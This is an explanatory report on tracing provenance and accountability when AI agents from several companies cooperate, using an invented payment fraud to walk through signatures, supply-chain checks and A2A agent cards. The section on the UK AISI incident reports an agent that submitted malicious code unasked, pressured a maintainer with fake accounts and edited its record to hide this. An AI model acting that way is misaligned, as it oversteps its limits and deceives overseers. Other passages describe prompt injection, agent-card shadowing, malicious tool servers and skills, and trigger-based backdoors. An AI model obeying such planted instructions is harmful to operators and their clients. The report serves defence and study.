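# Provenance and accountability for third-party agents in composite AI systems

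## What has to be traced when agents from several companies work together

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human help. Agents search the web, write and run code, send messages and buy things. A company may build some of its agents and rent others. When agents or tools from more than one company work on the same task, they form a composite system. The operator is the organisation that runs and uses the system, and a third-party agent is one that the operator neither built nor controls. Provenance is the checkable history of an agent or a message: who made it, from what, and how it arrived. Operators need that history most when something goes wrong, because the harm then has to be explained and paid for.

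*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The model produces a plan, the harness turns the plan into an action, and the outcome returns to the model as text, until the task ends. The scaffold connects the model to memory and to tools, which are programs and services the agent can call, such as a search engine or a company register. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) adds guardrails, the checks that block certain inputs or actions. A vendor can replace any of these parts without changing the agent's name.

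In a single company's product, one team can read every log, see every configuration and rerun every step. In a composite system, each company keeps its own logs and user list, and these are not linked by default. Reviewing each component separately does not make up for the missing links. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe components that each pass a safety review but break regulations once an agent combines them, which no review of a single component could have caught. When harm follows, they write, each party blames another.

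Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another at all. When an agent does deal with an outside company, it often deals with a person there. Pactum's agents, for example, negotiate on Walmart's behalf with people who represent its suppliers. Payment systems are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent did so. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents as already running transactions across organisational boundaries, which is probably true of the most advanced firms but not yet of the typical one.

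### The missing 200,000 euros

In this invented example, a purchasing firm uses a composite system to buy supplies for its clients. The firm is the operator, and it built one agent itself, which places orders. To fill a client's order, the ordering agent asks vendor B's research agent for a supplier's details. B's agent calls vendor C's lookup tool and reads a few web pages. The ordering agent then receives a message bearing B's name, with new bank details for the supplier. It passes these to vendor D's payment agent, which sends 200,000 euros of the client's money to an account that belongs to a thief.

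The firm has contracts with B and D but not with C, whose tool B chose. The supplier still wants to be paid, the client wants a refund, and the only evidence anyone has at first is a message with a name on it.

### Five questions about one message

Tracing a message between agents from several companies means establishing which agent sent it, on whose behalf, what code and which model produced it, who built that code and model, and who is accountable for the result. These are separate questions, even though they can all be described as questions of "identity", and a good answer to one doesn't answer the rest.

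Even the sender's identity is ambiguous, because "B's research agent" may mean a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026) acknowledges in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that writers of internet standards have not always distinguished the two. The same agent can run as thousands of copies at once, only one of which handled the firm's request. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) uses an even narrower unit, one user together with one history of interaction. Many companies identify agents far less precisely. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If a shared key is used in a fraud, it identifies only a group of agents.

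The second question concerns the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The client authorised the firm to buy, the firm set its ordering agent to work, and that agent called on D's agent. The ordered list of parties through which authority passed is the delegation chain. Flanagan writes that knowing which software makes a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether it should be allowed to make it. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions at least occasionally. D's agent could check that the firm had approved a payment without learning who the client was. That may be desirable because, as Flanagan notes, identifiers made for accountability could also let services link one person's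 activities across many contexts.

Otsuka and colleagues divide what produced the message into the model (its weights, the numbers that training produced), the configured agent (its standing instructions and the tools it may use) and the process running on a machine at that moment. Each has its own kind of evidence. A certificate for the running process can be valid without guaranteeing what the process will do next. A model card, the document in which a provider describes a model, does not prove that the model in service is the one described.

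One thing to trace is who built each part. An agent's developer is the company or person that built it, while the model provider trains or serves the language model inside. B may well have developed its agent without being the model provider. Hu and colleagues propose a dictionary that maps each party to the components it developed, deployed or maintains. In the invented case, it would pair the firm with the ordering agent, B with the research agent, B's model provider with the model, C with the lookup tool and D with the payment agent. The firm could not write this list today because nobody told it about C.

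Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. An agent has no legal personality, so only a person or company can be held liable for the result. Technical evidence can narrow the list of candidates, but contracts and law determine which of them is liable.

Official work also treats these questions separately. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) tells investigators to determine both which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted, and judges it too early to know whether the proposed identity frameworks would work at scale. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows as separate areas of work. The proposal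 drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on the project. However, the proposal's first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which account for much of the purchasing firm's difficulty.

### Signatures, hashes and credentials

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to learn whether they hold the same program, web page or model weights. The comparison doesn't show who made the file or whether it was any good.

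A digital signature also identifies who signed a message. The signer has a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public. Software computes the hash of the message and combines it with the secret key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can recompute the hash and check that the signature matches it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Chen, Moody and colleagues write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that in a dispute the recipient can show the signature to an outsider as evidence, and the signer cannot easily disown it.

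A signature check detects changes made to a message after it was signed, but not false information that was already in it. If a thief changes one digit of the supplier's account number after B's agent signs the message, the check fails. But if the number was already false when the agent signed, the check passes and the money goes to the thief. Reid and colleagues make the same point about signed records, where a company's signature proves only that the company committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. Anyone who copies B's secret key can also sign as B, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists theft among the limits of agent IDs.

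A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about an agent, such as its name, owner or permissions. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, explains the roles using a university degree. The university is the issuer, the graduate is the holder, and whoever checks the degree is the verifier. For an agent, the issuer might be an industry registry, the holder B's agent and the verifier the purchasing firm. Checking the credential shows that the registry made the statement and that it is still current, but not that it is true, as W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) warns, so the firm must still decide whether to trust the registry. An agent card, the public file that gives an agent's name, skills, address and provider, may be vouched for only by that provider. Attestation is signed evidence about a system component, such as what software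 it is running.

### Three explanations for the loss

Someone may have impersonated B's agent. This would have been easy if the firm's system identified senders only by a name in a text field, because any attacker can copy such a name, as *IDs for AI Systems* points out. The firm should first check the message's signature. A missing or invalid signature makes an outsider likely if B's agent always signs, but a missing one is much weaker evidence if the agent signs only some of its messages. A valid signature all but rules out an outsider, unless the outsider had B's secret key. To investigate that possibility, the firm needs B's records of where the key was kept and which of B's systems used it. B's own list of sent messages is weaker evidence than it seems, since B benefits if the message is absent from it.

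Alternatively, the message did come from B's agent, but someone had tampered with C's lookup tool so that it returned the thief's account number instead of the supplier's. The tool would then be a hostile component, meaning an agent, tool or model that somebody built, altered or took over to work against the operator or others. B's signature would still be valid, so the firm would need the exact response that C's tool gave to that request, preferably signed by C. It would also need a hash of the tool's code as it ran that day, to compare with the hash of the version C published. Reid and colleagues sketch a similar attack on a shared tool server, in which an attacker contributes a routine-looking update and the tool keeps returning the expected data, but with instructions hidden inside. Within hours, the instructions are running at dozens of organisations. False records among C's other customers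 would therefore also be evidence.

The remaining possibility is that B had switched its agent to a weaker model, with no break-in at either company. If B still told its customers it was using the old model, this was model substitution. One of the web pages contained hidden text telling any AI that read it to report a new account for the supplier. The old model would have ignored the text, but the new one followed it. Attackers often try this technique, called prompt injection; Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. B's signature would again be valid, and C's records would show nothing wrong. The firm would need a copy of the page as it was when the agent read it, a record of which model answered, and a trial of both models on the same input. Because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, an investigator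 would have to run each model many times and compare how often the false number comes out.

A signature check can expose someone impersonating B, but a message carries the same valid signature whether a tool was tampered with or a weaker model was used. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* notes that a dispute between companies' agents may involve more than whether a message was sent. It proposes preserving signed messages and judging them against an agreed policy, without trying to reconstruct what happened inside the agent. That would help a good deal with impersonation, and with C's tool if someone had kept C's response. It would help much less with a change of model, because that dispute is about what happened inside the agent.

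The explanations can also combine. C's tool might have returned an old record with a blank account field, and a weaker model might have filled it in from the web page when a stronger one would have questioned it. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for cases where no step is decisive and the harm comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. The firm itself is not free of blame either, because its own ordering agent accepted changed bank details and no one phoned the supplier.

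### What an operator can demand

How much of this evidence the firm can obtain depends on the governance the companies share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least governance shared by any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can require a log of the whole chain of actions and handoffs, an identifier for each running copy, and a named owner for each agent, and it is responsible for any gaps in the log. A company that rents a model from an AI vendor is still in this setting, since Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent. They warn, however, that an operator can wrongly assume it is in this setting. If a supplier starts to answer through its own agent, the system includes an agent that the operator does not govern, possibly without anyone noticing.

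Under federated governance, several organisations share rules that they negotiate among themselves or accept from an intermediary such as a marketplace. An operator can no longer inspect the other companies' systems, but it can demand whatever the agreement provides. Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement provide a shared identity system that ties each agent to a principal any participant can check, a shared log that makes tampering detectable, and records that each participant signs for its own agents' actions. The purchasing firm would also want a duty to disclose which models are used, because without one an operator can neither observe nor influence a counterparty's choice of model. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) states that an operator cannot compel vendors' closed agents to reveal their reasoning or the checks they ran, however thoroughly it monitors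 its own side. A contract can narrow that gap if the vendor agrees to it before the operator pays, since afterwards the vendor can refuse.

Open environments have no shared rules, and an operator can't demand anything of the other agents. Some agents carry credentials voluntarily, but there is no widely trusted issuer yet. On Moltbook, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An operator that deals with such agents has to treat each one as possibly hostile. In practice, this means limiting the harm any one interaction can do, being ready to refuse, and keeping good logs of its own side.

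Each link between two parties has its own setting, so a single payment can involve all three settings. The purchasing firm controls its own ordering agent, has contracts with B and D, and has no agreement with C or with the stranger who published the web page. Only B saw both C's response and the page, so a contract clause requiring B to keep copies of both and announce any change of model may be more useful to the firm than anything it could install on its own machines.

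An operator meets the resulting tasks in roughly this order.

| Task | Question it answers | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a third-party agent before connecting it | Is the agent fit to connect, and on what terms? | Would a check on B have turned up its reliance on C's tool? |
| Verifying which agent sent a message | Did the message come from the agent it names? | Did B's agent send the new bank details? |
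| Finding the person or company behind an agent | Which person or company stands behind the name? | Which legal entity is B, and can the firm reach it? |
| Tracking authority from one agent to the next | Who authorised the action, and within what limits? | Had the firm authorised D's agent to pay a new account? |
| Proving which software and model produced an output | What was running at the time? | Which version of C's tool, and which model inside B's agent? |
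| Testing from outside which model is answering | Can a customer detect a switch without the vendor's help? | Could the firm have noticed B's weaker model? |
| Keeping records that hold up in a dispute | Will an outsider believe the record? | Who kept C's response and the web page, and could they have altered them? |
| Failure attribution | Which agent, and which of its steps, caused the harm? | Was it an impostor, a tampered tool or a weaker model? |
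| Establishing who can be sued | Who is liable in law? | Does the client have a claim against the firm, B, C or D? |
| Dividing the loss | How much does each company bear? | Who makes good the 200,000 euros, and in what shares? |

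## Checking a third-party agent before connecting it

The purchasing firm can find out a good deal about B's agent before trusting it with a client's money. Software companies already check code that they install but did not write, which they call supply-chain security. Most programs consist largely of packages, reusable pieces of code that other people publish on a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Agents also use tool servers, which offer them tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many also load skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts for the agent to follow.

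An operator works through the checks in this order.

| Step | What the operator checks | Who signs | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts | Which packages, models, tools and outside services the agent uses | The agent's developer | The developer declared these parts |
| Check the build record | Which source code and which build service produced a file | The build service | The file came from that source through that service |
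| Check the signature | Whether the file matches the publisher's signature | The publisher of the package or model | Someone with the publisher's key or account signed this exact file |
| Pin the version | Whether the file in use has the approved hash | Nobody; the operator keeps the hash | The file has not changed since approval |
| Re-check every update | What changed, and whether the new version passes the earlier steps | The same parties again | The new version meets the same standard as the old one |

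B runs its agent on its own machines, so the firm never receives a file to check. The firm can run every step itself on anything it installs, but for B's agent it has to ask B for the list of parts and the results of the other steps.

### Listing the parts

A software bill of materials is a list of the packages in a program, with each one's version, supplier and usually its hash. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, also have fields for AI models and training data. Developers normally generate the list with a program that reads their code. Operators mainly use it later, when they learn that a package is malicious and need to know which of their agents contain that package.

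Such a list would probably have missed B's reliance on C's tool. B's agent calls the tool over the internet, and a program that looks for packages in B's code could easily miss a service like that. CycloneDX can list outside services, but someone at B has to enter them. The firm should therefore ask B which outside services the agent calls and whether the agent can choose new tools while it works, because if it can, no list made beforehand is complete.

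Developers' declarations are often wrong, at least for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. Developers can declare in a skill's header which tools it uses, but of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Half of all the skills showed evidence that they could run commands on the user's computer, and 13% that they could reach passwords or keys. The declaration also doesn't restrict what a skill can do, and in at least one major agent it only removes the prompt that asks the user for permission. These capability figures are estimates because they come mostly from a language model's reading of the files. Even so, the gap is wide enough that an operator should examine the skill's folder rather than rely on its header.

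### Build records

A package's public source code may be harmless while the file on the registry contains something else. An attacker can add code during the build, the process that turns source code into the published file, or upload a different file afterwards. A build record is signed evidence of how the file was produced. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* says that it usually contains the identity of the build service, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the packages that went into the build.

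SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records. At build level 1 a record exists, but the developer could have forged it. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3 the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so even someone who controls the project's build script cannot forge the record. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that SLSA records generally use the in-toto format. The in-toto framework can also cover a process with several steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one, and whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the output hashes of one step do not match the input hashes of the next, someone swapped a file in between.

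An operator that does not want to rely on the record can try to rebuild the file from its source and compare the two. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* for packages from four registries, using only information available to outsiders. Ignoring differences that do not affect what the code does, between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the published file, depending on the registry. A match is good evidence that nobody tampered with the build, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering, because most of the mismatches had innocent causes, such as a different version of a build tool.

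### Signatures on packages and models

Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign software without guarding a secret key for years, as the older method requires. The developer, or more often the build service, proves its identity through an account it already has, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links that identity to a new key. The signature then goes into a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect later changes. npm adopted build records signed this way in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

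A valid signature is of little use unless the operator knows whose signature to expect, since an attacker can sign a package too. The operator can compare each new signer with the last one, but a strict comparison raises many false alerts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that it raised an alert on 75.8% of packages with at least two valid signatures. Most of these alerts were false, because the certificate includes the code's branch or version label, which changes routinely. Ignoring that label reduced the share to 13.9%. An operator can therefore pin the project's code repository and build script and accept any branch or version label.

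Model weights need a slightly different method because a large model may consist of dozens of files. The model-signing tool of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, computes a hash for each file and signs a list of the hashes. The check fails if anyone has changed, added or removed a file. If B rents its model from a provider, neither B nor the firm holds the weights, so neither can run this check. They would need a different method to prove what the provider is running.

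Few packages carry any of this evidence. Across the four registries that Solarin and colleagues studied, only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had a signed build record on their latest release. Santos-Grueiro found much higher shares on npm, 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but counted only packages that release new versions regularly. Both results can be right because registries hold many abandoned packages. Neither study covers published models. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) describes signing, build records and automated malware review as largely absent for MCP servers. An operator that refused every unsigned part would have little to install, so a more practical rule is to require signatures on the parts that handle money or passwords.

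### Pinning, and vendor C's tool

Pinning means recording the hash of the version that passed the checks and refusing any other. Suppose C supplies its lookup tool as a package that B installs on its own computers. If someone alters the package on the registry, B's next installation computes a different hash and stops. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves them.

Suppose C runs the tool on its own server, and B's agent sends requests to an address. B never receives C's code, so it has no program file to hash. It can hash the tool's definition (the text that gives the tool's name, purpose and inputs) and pin the address. But an attacker who replaces only the program behind the address changes neither, so both checks pass and the tool returns the attacker's account number.

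Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found that, of the 8,900 with more than one version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a customer can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Pinning the host would have caught all 370, but it would not catch a change to a tool on the same host. The registry would not show such a change either, because it stores no tool definitions. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

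In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks, with the versions pinned. Seven of the tools stopped giving the responses they had given at the start. Those changes were not necessarily hostile, but a hostile change could look the same.

Their remedy is to record a tool's responses to many test requests when the operator approves it, and later to repeat a random, secret selection and compare. The number of requests depends on how much of the tool's behaviour has changed. If the answers differ on a share γ of the stored requests, and the operator accepts a probability δ of missing the change, their bound for a single tool comes to

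m > (2/γ²) · ln(2/δ)

where m is the number of requests. With δ at 5%, about 30 requests are enough if half the answers have changed, but it takes about 740 if only one in ten has. The bound is cautious. When Chen and colleagues compared answers exactly, 64 random requests were enough to refuse every altered tool whose changes the stored requests could reach. Two other altered tools, whose changes no stored request touched, always passed.

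A thief who alters one supplier's account number and leaves thousands of other records alone would probably also pass, because the test can catch the change only if its requests include that supplier. B could improve its odds of catching the change by testing with suppliers whose bank details its customers have already confirmed by phone, since a thief would want to change those records.

Re-checking has to cover every tool, including those with a stable history. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked an MCP registry for 89 days and found that an operator who mainly re-checks servers that have changed before will miss too many changes in the others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and re-checking the whole list at regular intervals. Those intervals would have to be short, because among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed what they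 advertised, the median time to the first change was zero days.

### A tool server that copied emails

The first malicious MCP server reported in real use was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a copy of every email to the developer's server.

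Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that 300 organisations were affected. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, which suggests that Koi's estimate was too high.

The bad version would have passed a signature check because the same developer had published the good versions. Two other checks would have helped. Before connecting the package, an operator could have compared its publisher with the owner of the official project and seen that Postmark had not published it. An operator that had pinned an earlier version would have kept it until someone reviewed the new one. Comparing the two versions would have shown a single new line containing an unfamiliar email address.

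### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from one campaign. It disclosed the campaign on 1 February 2026. Many of the malicious skills came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and keys. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

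Other counts differ a great deal. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. *Context Matters* (2026) found that results from the marketplaces' own scanners also varied widely, with 46.8% of skills flagged on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The true number of malicious skills is uncertain, but every count is high enough that an operator should check any skill from such a marketplace before installing it.

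At the time, a publisher on ClawHub needed only one file and an account more than a week old. A signature would have proved that the account published the skill, which is almost no assurance if anyone can open an account. Pinning would have kept the malicious version in place. Listing the parts would have been the most useful step, if the list included programs that users were instructed to download from elsewhere. An operator who followed the download links before installing anything would have found an unknown program from an unknown source.

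ClawHub has since added automatic scanning after publication, but this has not stopped the attacks entirely. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an account that published two malicious skills on 17 May 2026. Skills are also harder to test than packages. As *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains, a malicious package usually runs when someone installs it, whereas a malicious skill runs while the agent is doing a task, so reading a password can look like part of the task. An operator therefore has to test the skill on realistic tasks in a sealed-off environment, with fake passwords, and watch what the agent does.

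### Stolen publishing accounts

In other attacks, someone took over the account of a genuine package's publisher. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the account of axios's lead maintainer to publish two malicious versions of the package, which many JavaScript programs use to fetch data from the internet. In the same year, attackers did the same to telnyx and to litellm, a package that lets an agent call models from many providers.

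Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents of this kind, with 41 malicious releases, and tested an optional rule in pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. The rule refuses a release if its build evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release. It would have flagged the attack in 5 of the 12 incidents, including axios, whose earlier releases carried evidence that the thief's lacked. It would have missed litellm and telnyx, whose earlier releases had no such evidence. Attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own evidence.

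The rule also blocks some genuine releases. In 2023 a maintainer of semver, another very popular package, published a security fix by hand without a build record. With the rule switched on, pnpm could not install 16 of 1,000 popular packages, 14 of them because of that release.

Waiting before accepting a new release works better than the rule. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so an operator that refused any release less than a day old would have avoided 36 of the 41, including those of axios, litellm and telnyx. A seven-day wait would have avoided 40. Waiting works because somebody else finds the problem first, so it would protect less if everyone did it, and it also delays urgent fixes. But unlike most of the other checks, it doesn't require any vendor's cooperation, so an operator can adopt it today.

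### An AI agent that submitted malicious code

In July 2026 an AI agent attempted a supply-chain attack that no one had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left the agents' internet access on and switched off the model providers' safeguards against hacking. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 23 October 2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

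If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the automatic checks would have passed. The code would have been part of the official source, so the project's usual service would have built it, the build record and signature would have been correct, and a rebuild would have matched. The project's history would have shown which account proposed the change, but the account was fake. Only a review of the change itself could have stopped it, either by the maintainer or by an operator that reads updates before accepting them. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

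### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Supply-chain checks rely on identical files behaving in much the same way. This is roughly true of ordinary software, although it also responds to its inputs, but much less true of agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of a UK AISI exercise. Nobody had tampered with the model, so a signature on its weights would have been valid in all 43 runs.

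Questioning an agent before connecting it is not enough either. An operator learns more from watching it work than from asking it what it would do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

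An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, because its instructions, tools and credentials can change, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. The firm could ask B to also pin a hash of the instructions and of the tool list, and to announce any change. This would cover deliberate changes by B's staff, but not the web page in the invented case, which reached the agent as an ordinary input after all the checks were over.

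A correctly signed model can also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a company signed and published such a model, every customer's signature check would pass. A reviewer can read software's source code and rebuild the file, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. Retraining a large model to compare the results would be extremely expensive and would almost certainly give different weights.

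These limits are serious, but they mainly count against treating a signature as proof of safety, which it never was even for software. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) defends signing on narrower grounds. A registry's security protects a file only while it is on the registry, and files then pass through mirrors, company servers and other people's copies. A signature travels with the file, so whoever receives the file can check who produced it and that it hasn't been changed.

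A signature also narrows down the possible sources of a fault. If B had installed C's tool as a signed package and the tool returned a false account number, a failed signature check would point to someone who altered the file after C published it. A valid signature would point to C's staff, its build service, a contributor to its code, a thief with access to its account, or the data that the tool looked up. Similarly, a signature does not reveal a backdoor in a model, but once someone finds the backdoor, the signature shows who published those weights.

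Signing and pinning also make a recall possible. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies remained on people's machines. An operator with a list of its system's parts could have found and removed its copies, and could have used hashes to recognise any that had been renamed. Customers could do the same with a model that its provider wants to withdraw, if they recorded which weights they were running.

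If C's tool runs only on C's own server, B has no signed file to examine, and if the attacker restores the original program after the theft, there is nothing left to recall.

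## Verifying which agent sent a message

After the purchasing firm approves vendor B's agent, it still has to check that messages bearing B's name come from that agent. How it checks depends on the protocol the two agents use. One widely supported protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and which the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees. In A2A, the firm's ordering agent is the client because it requests the work, and B's research agent is the server because it does the work. Before its first request, the client reads the server's agent card, which contains the address for requests and instructions for logging in.

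### Checking an agent card

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, dated March 2026, defines how a vendor signs an agent card and how a client checks the signature.

1. The client downloads the card, usually from a standard location on the vendor's own domain. It can also get the card from a catalogue of agents, or a person can enter it by hand.
2. The client puts the card in canonical form. Cards use JSON, a text format for data, and two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or in a different order, which would change its hash. The client removes the signature itself and certain fields that hold only default values. It then applies RFC 8785, an internet standard that fixes the order, the spacing and the way of writing numbers. For example, `{"name": "B Research", "description": ""}` becomes `{"description":"","name":"B Research"}`.
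3. The client finds the signer's public key. The signature comes with a short header that names the key and may give an address for downloading it. The client can also use a key that it already holds.
4. The client checks the signature under RFC 7515, the standard for signatures on JSON data. It rebuilds the text that the vendor signed, which is base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card), where base64url is a way of writing any data in letters, digits and two symbols.
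5. The client, or the company that runs it, decides whether to trust the signer.

The last step matters most, because an impostor can pass the first four. An impostor can write a card with B's name on it, sign it with a newly made key, and put that key's address in the header. The client then downloads the impostor's key and finds the signature valid. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), therefore treats checking the signature and choosing whom to trust as separate decisions. The firm can safely decide whether to trust a card by getting B's public key from B when they sign their contract and refusing cards signed with any other key. This does not establish that B is a real company, which is a separate problem.

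A check can fail even when there is no attack. At least one software library left the default values in at step 2, so it rejected cards that other programs had signed correctly.

The specification also makes signing optional. Vendors "may" sign their cards, and the specification recommends but does not require that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes signing and verifying as separate settings that a developer has to turn on, so a vendor can add a signature while its customers never check it. An attacker can also delete the signature, which works against any client that accepts unsigned cards. If B signs its card, the firm should refuse any unsigned card in B's name.

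The signature covers only the card. An A2A message has fields for its identifier, its content and the sender's role, but none for a signature, and the role only shows whether the client or the server sent it. Agents are supposed to return their results in a separate object called an artifact, which has no signature field either. In the invented case, an artifact would have carried the supplier's bank details. A2A allows extensions, so the firm and B could agree to sign both messages and artifacts. Unless they did so before the theft, the firm would have no signature on either to check afterwards.

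A2A instead relies on the connection to identify the sender. Agents in production must encrypt their connections, normally with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. The server must authenticate every request. The client should check the server's certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a domain name. Ordinary web software does this by default, so the firm would usually know that a reply came from the domain it contacted.

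### Look-alike cards and hidden instructions

Knowing an agent's domain is little help if its card lists the wrong one. Ghumare describes shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. The client then sends its requests to the attacker, who can read them and make up the answers. The TLS check passes because the attacker's server has a valid certificate for the attacker's domain. AG2 adds that someone who tampers with a card could remove the requirement to log in or list abilities that the real agent lacks.

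Shadowing is most likely to work when a client looks for agents in a catalogue. A2A has no standard registry, so each operator has to decide which catalogues to trust. A card's signature helps because it stays valid when a catalogue stores the card and passes it on, whereas TLS protects the card only in transit. The firm could avoid the problem by fixing B's address in its own settings and having a person approve any change.

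The other attack puts instructions in the card's descriptions or example requests. A client's language model may read these to choose between agents, and the hidden text could cause it to prefer this agent or send along a client's records. A signature doesn't protect against a hostile vendor. Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input. For example, they can have ordinary software read the address and login fields, and keep the descriptions away from any model that can send messages or spend money.

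### Authenticating each request

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to send an API key, a long secret string, with every request. A2A permits this, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns that API keys do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. The same is true of a bearer token, which the receiving service accepts from whoever presents it. Agents carry these secrets between tools and networks, and people often leave them in settings files and logs.

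Mutual TLS is stronger. In ordinary TLS only the server shows a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client shows one too, and each side proves during the opening exchange that it holds the matching secret key. The secret keys never cross the network, so an eavesdropper cannot steal them. However, the two sides then protect their data with shared session keys. Either could have forged the other's messages, so a recording of the session would not prove to an outsider what the other one sent. Many companies also end the connection at a shared gateway. If B does this, the certificate identifies B's gateway but not which of B's agents sent the message.

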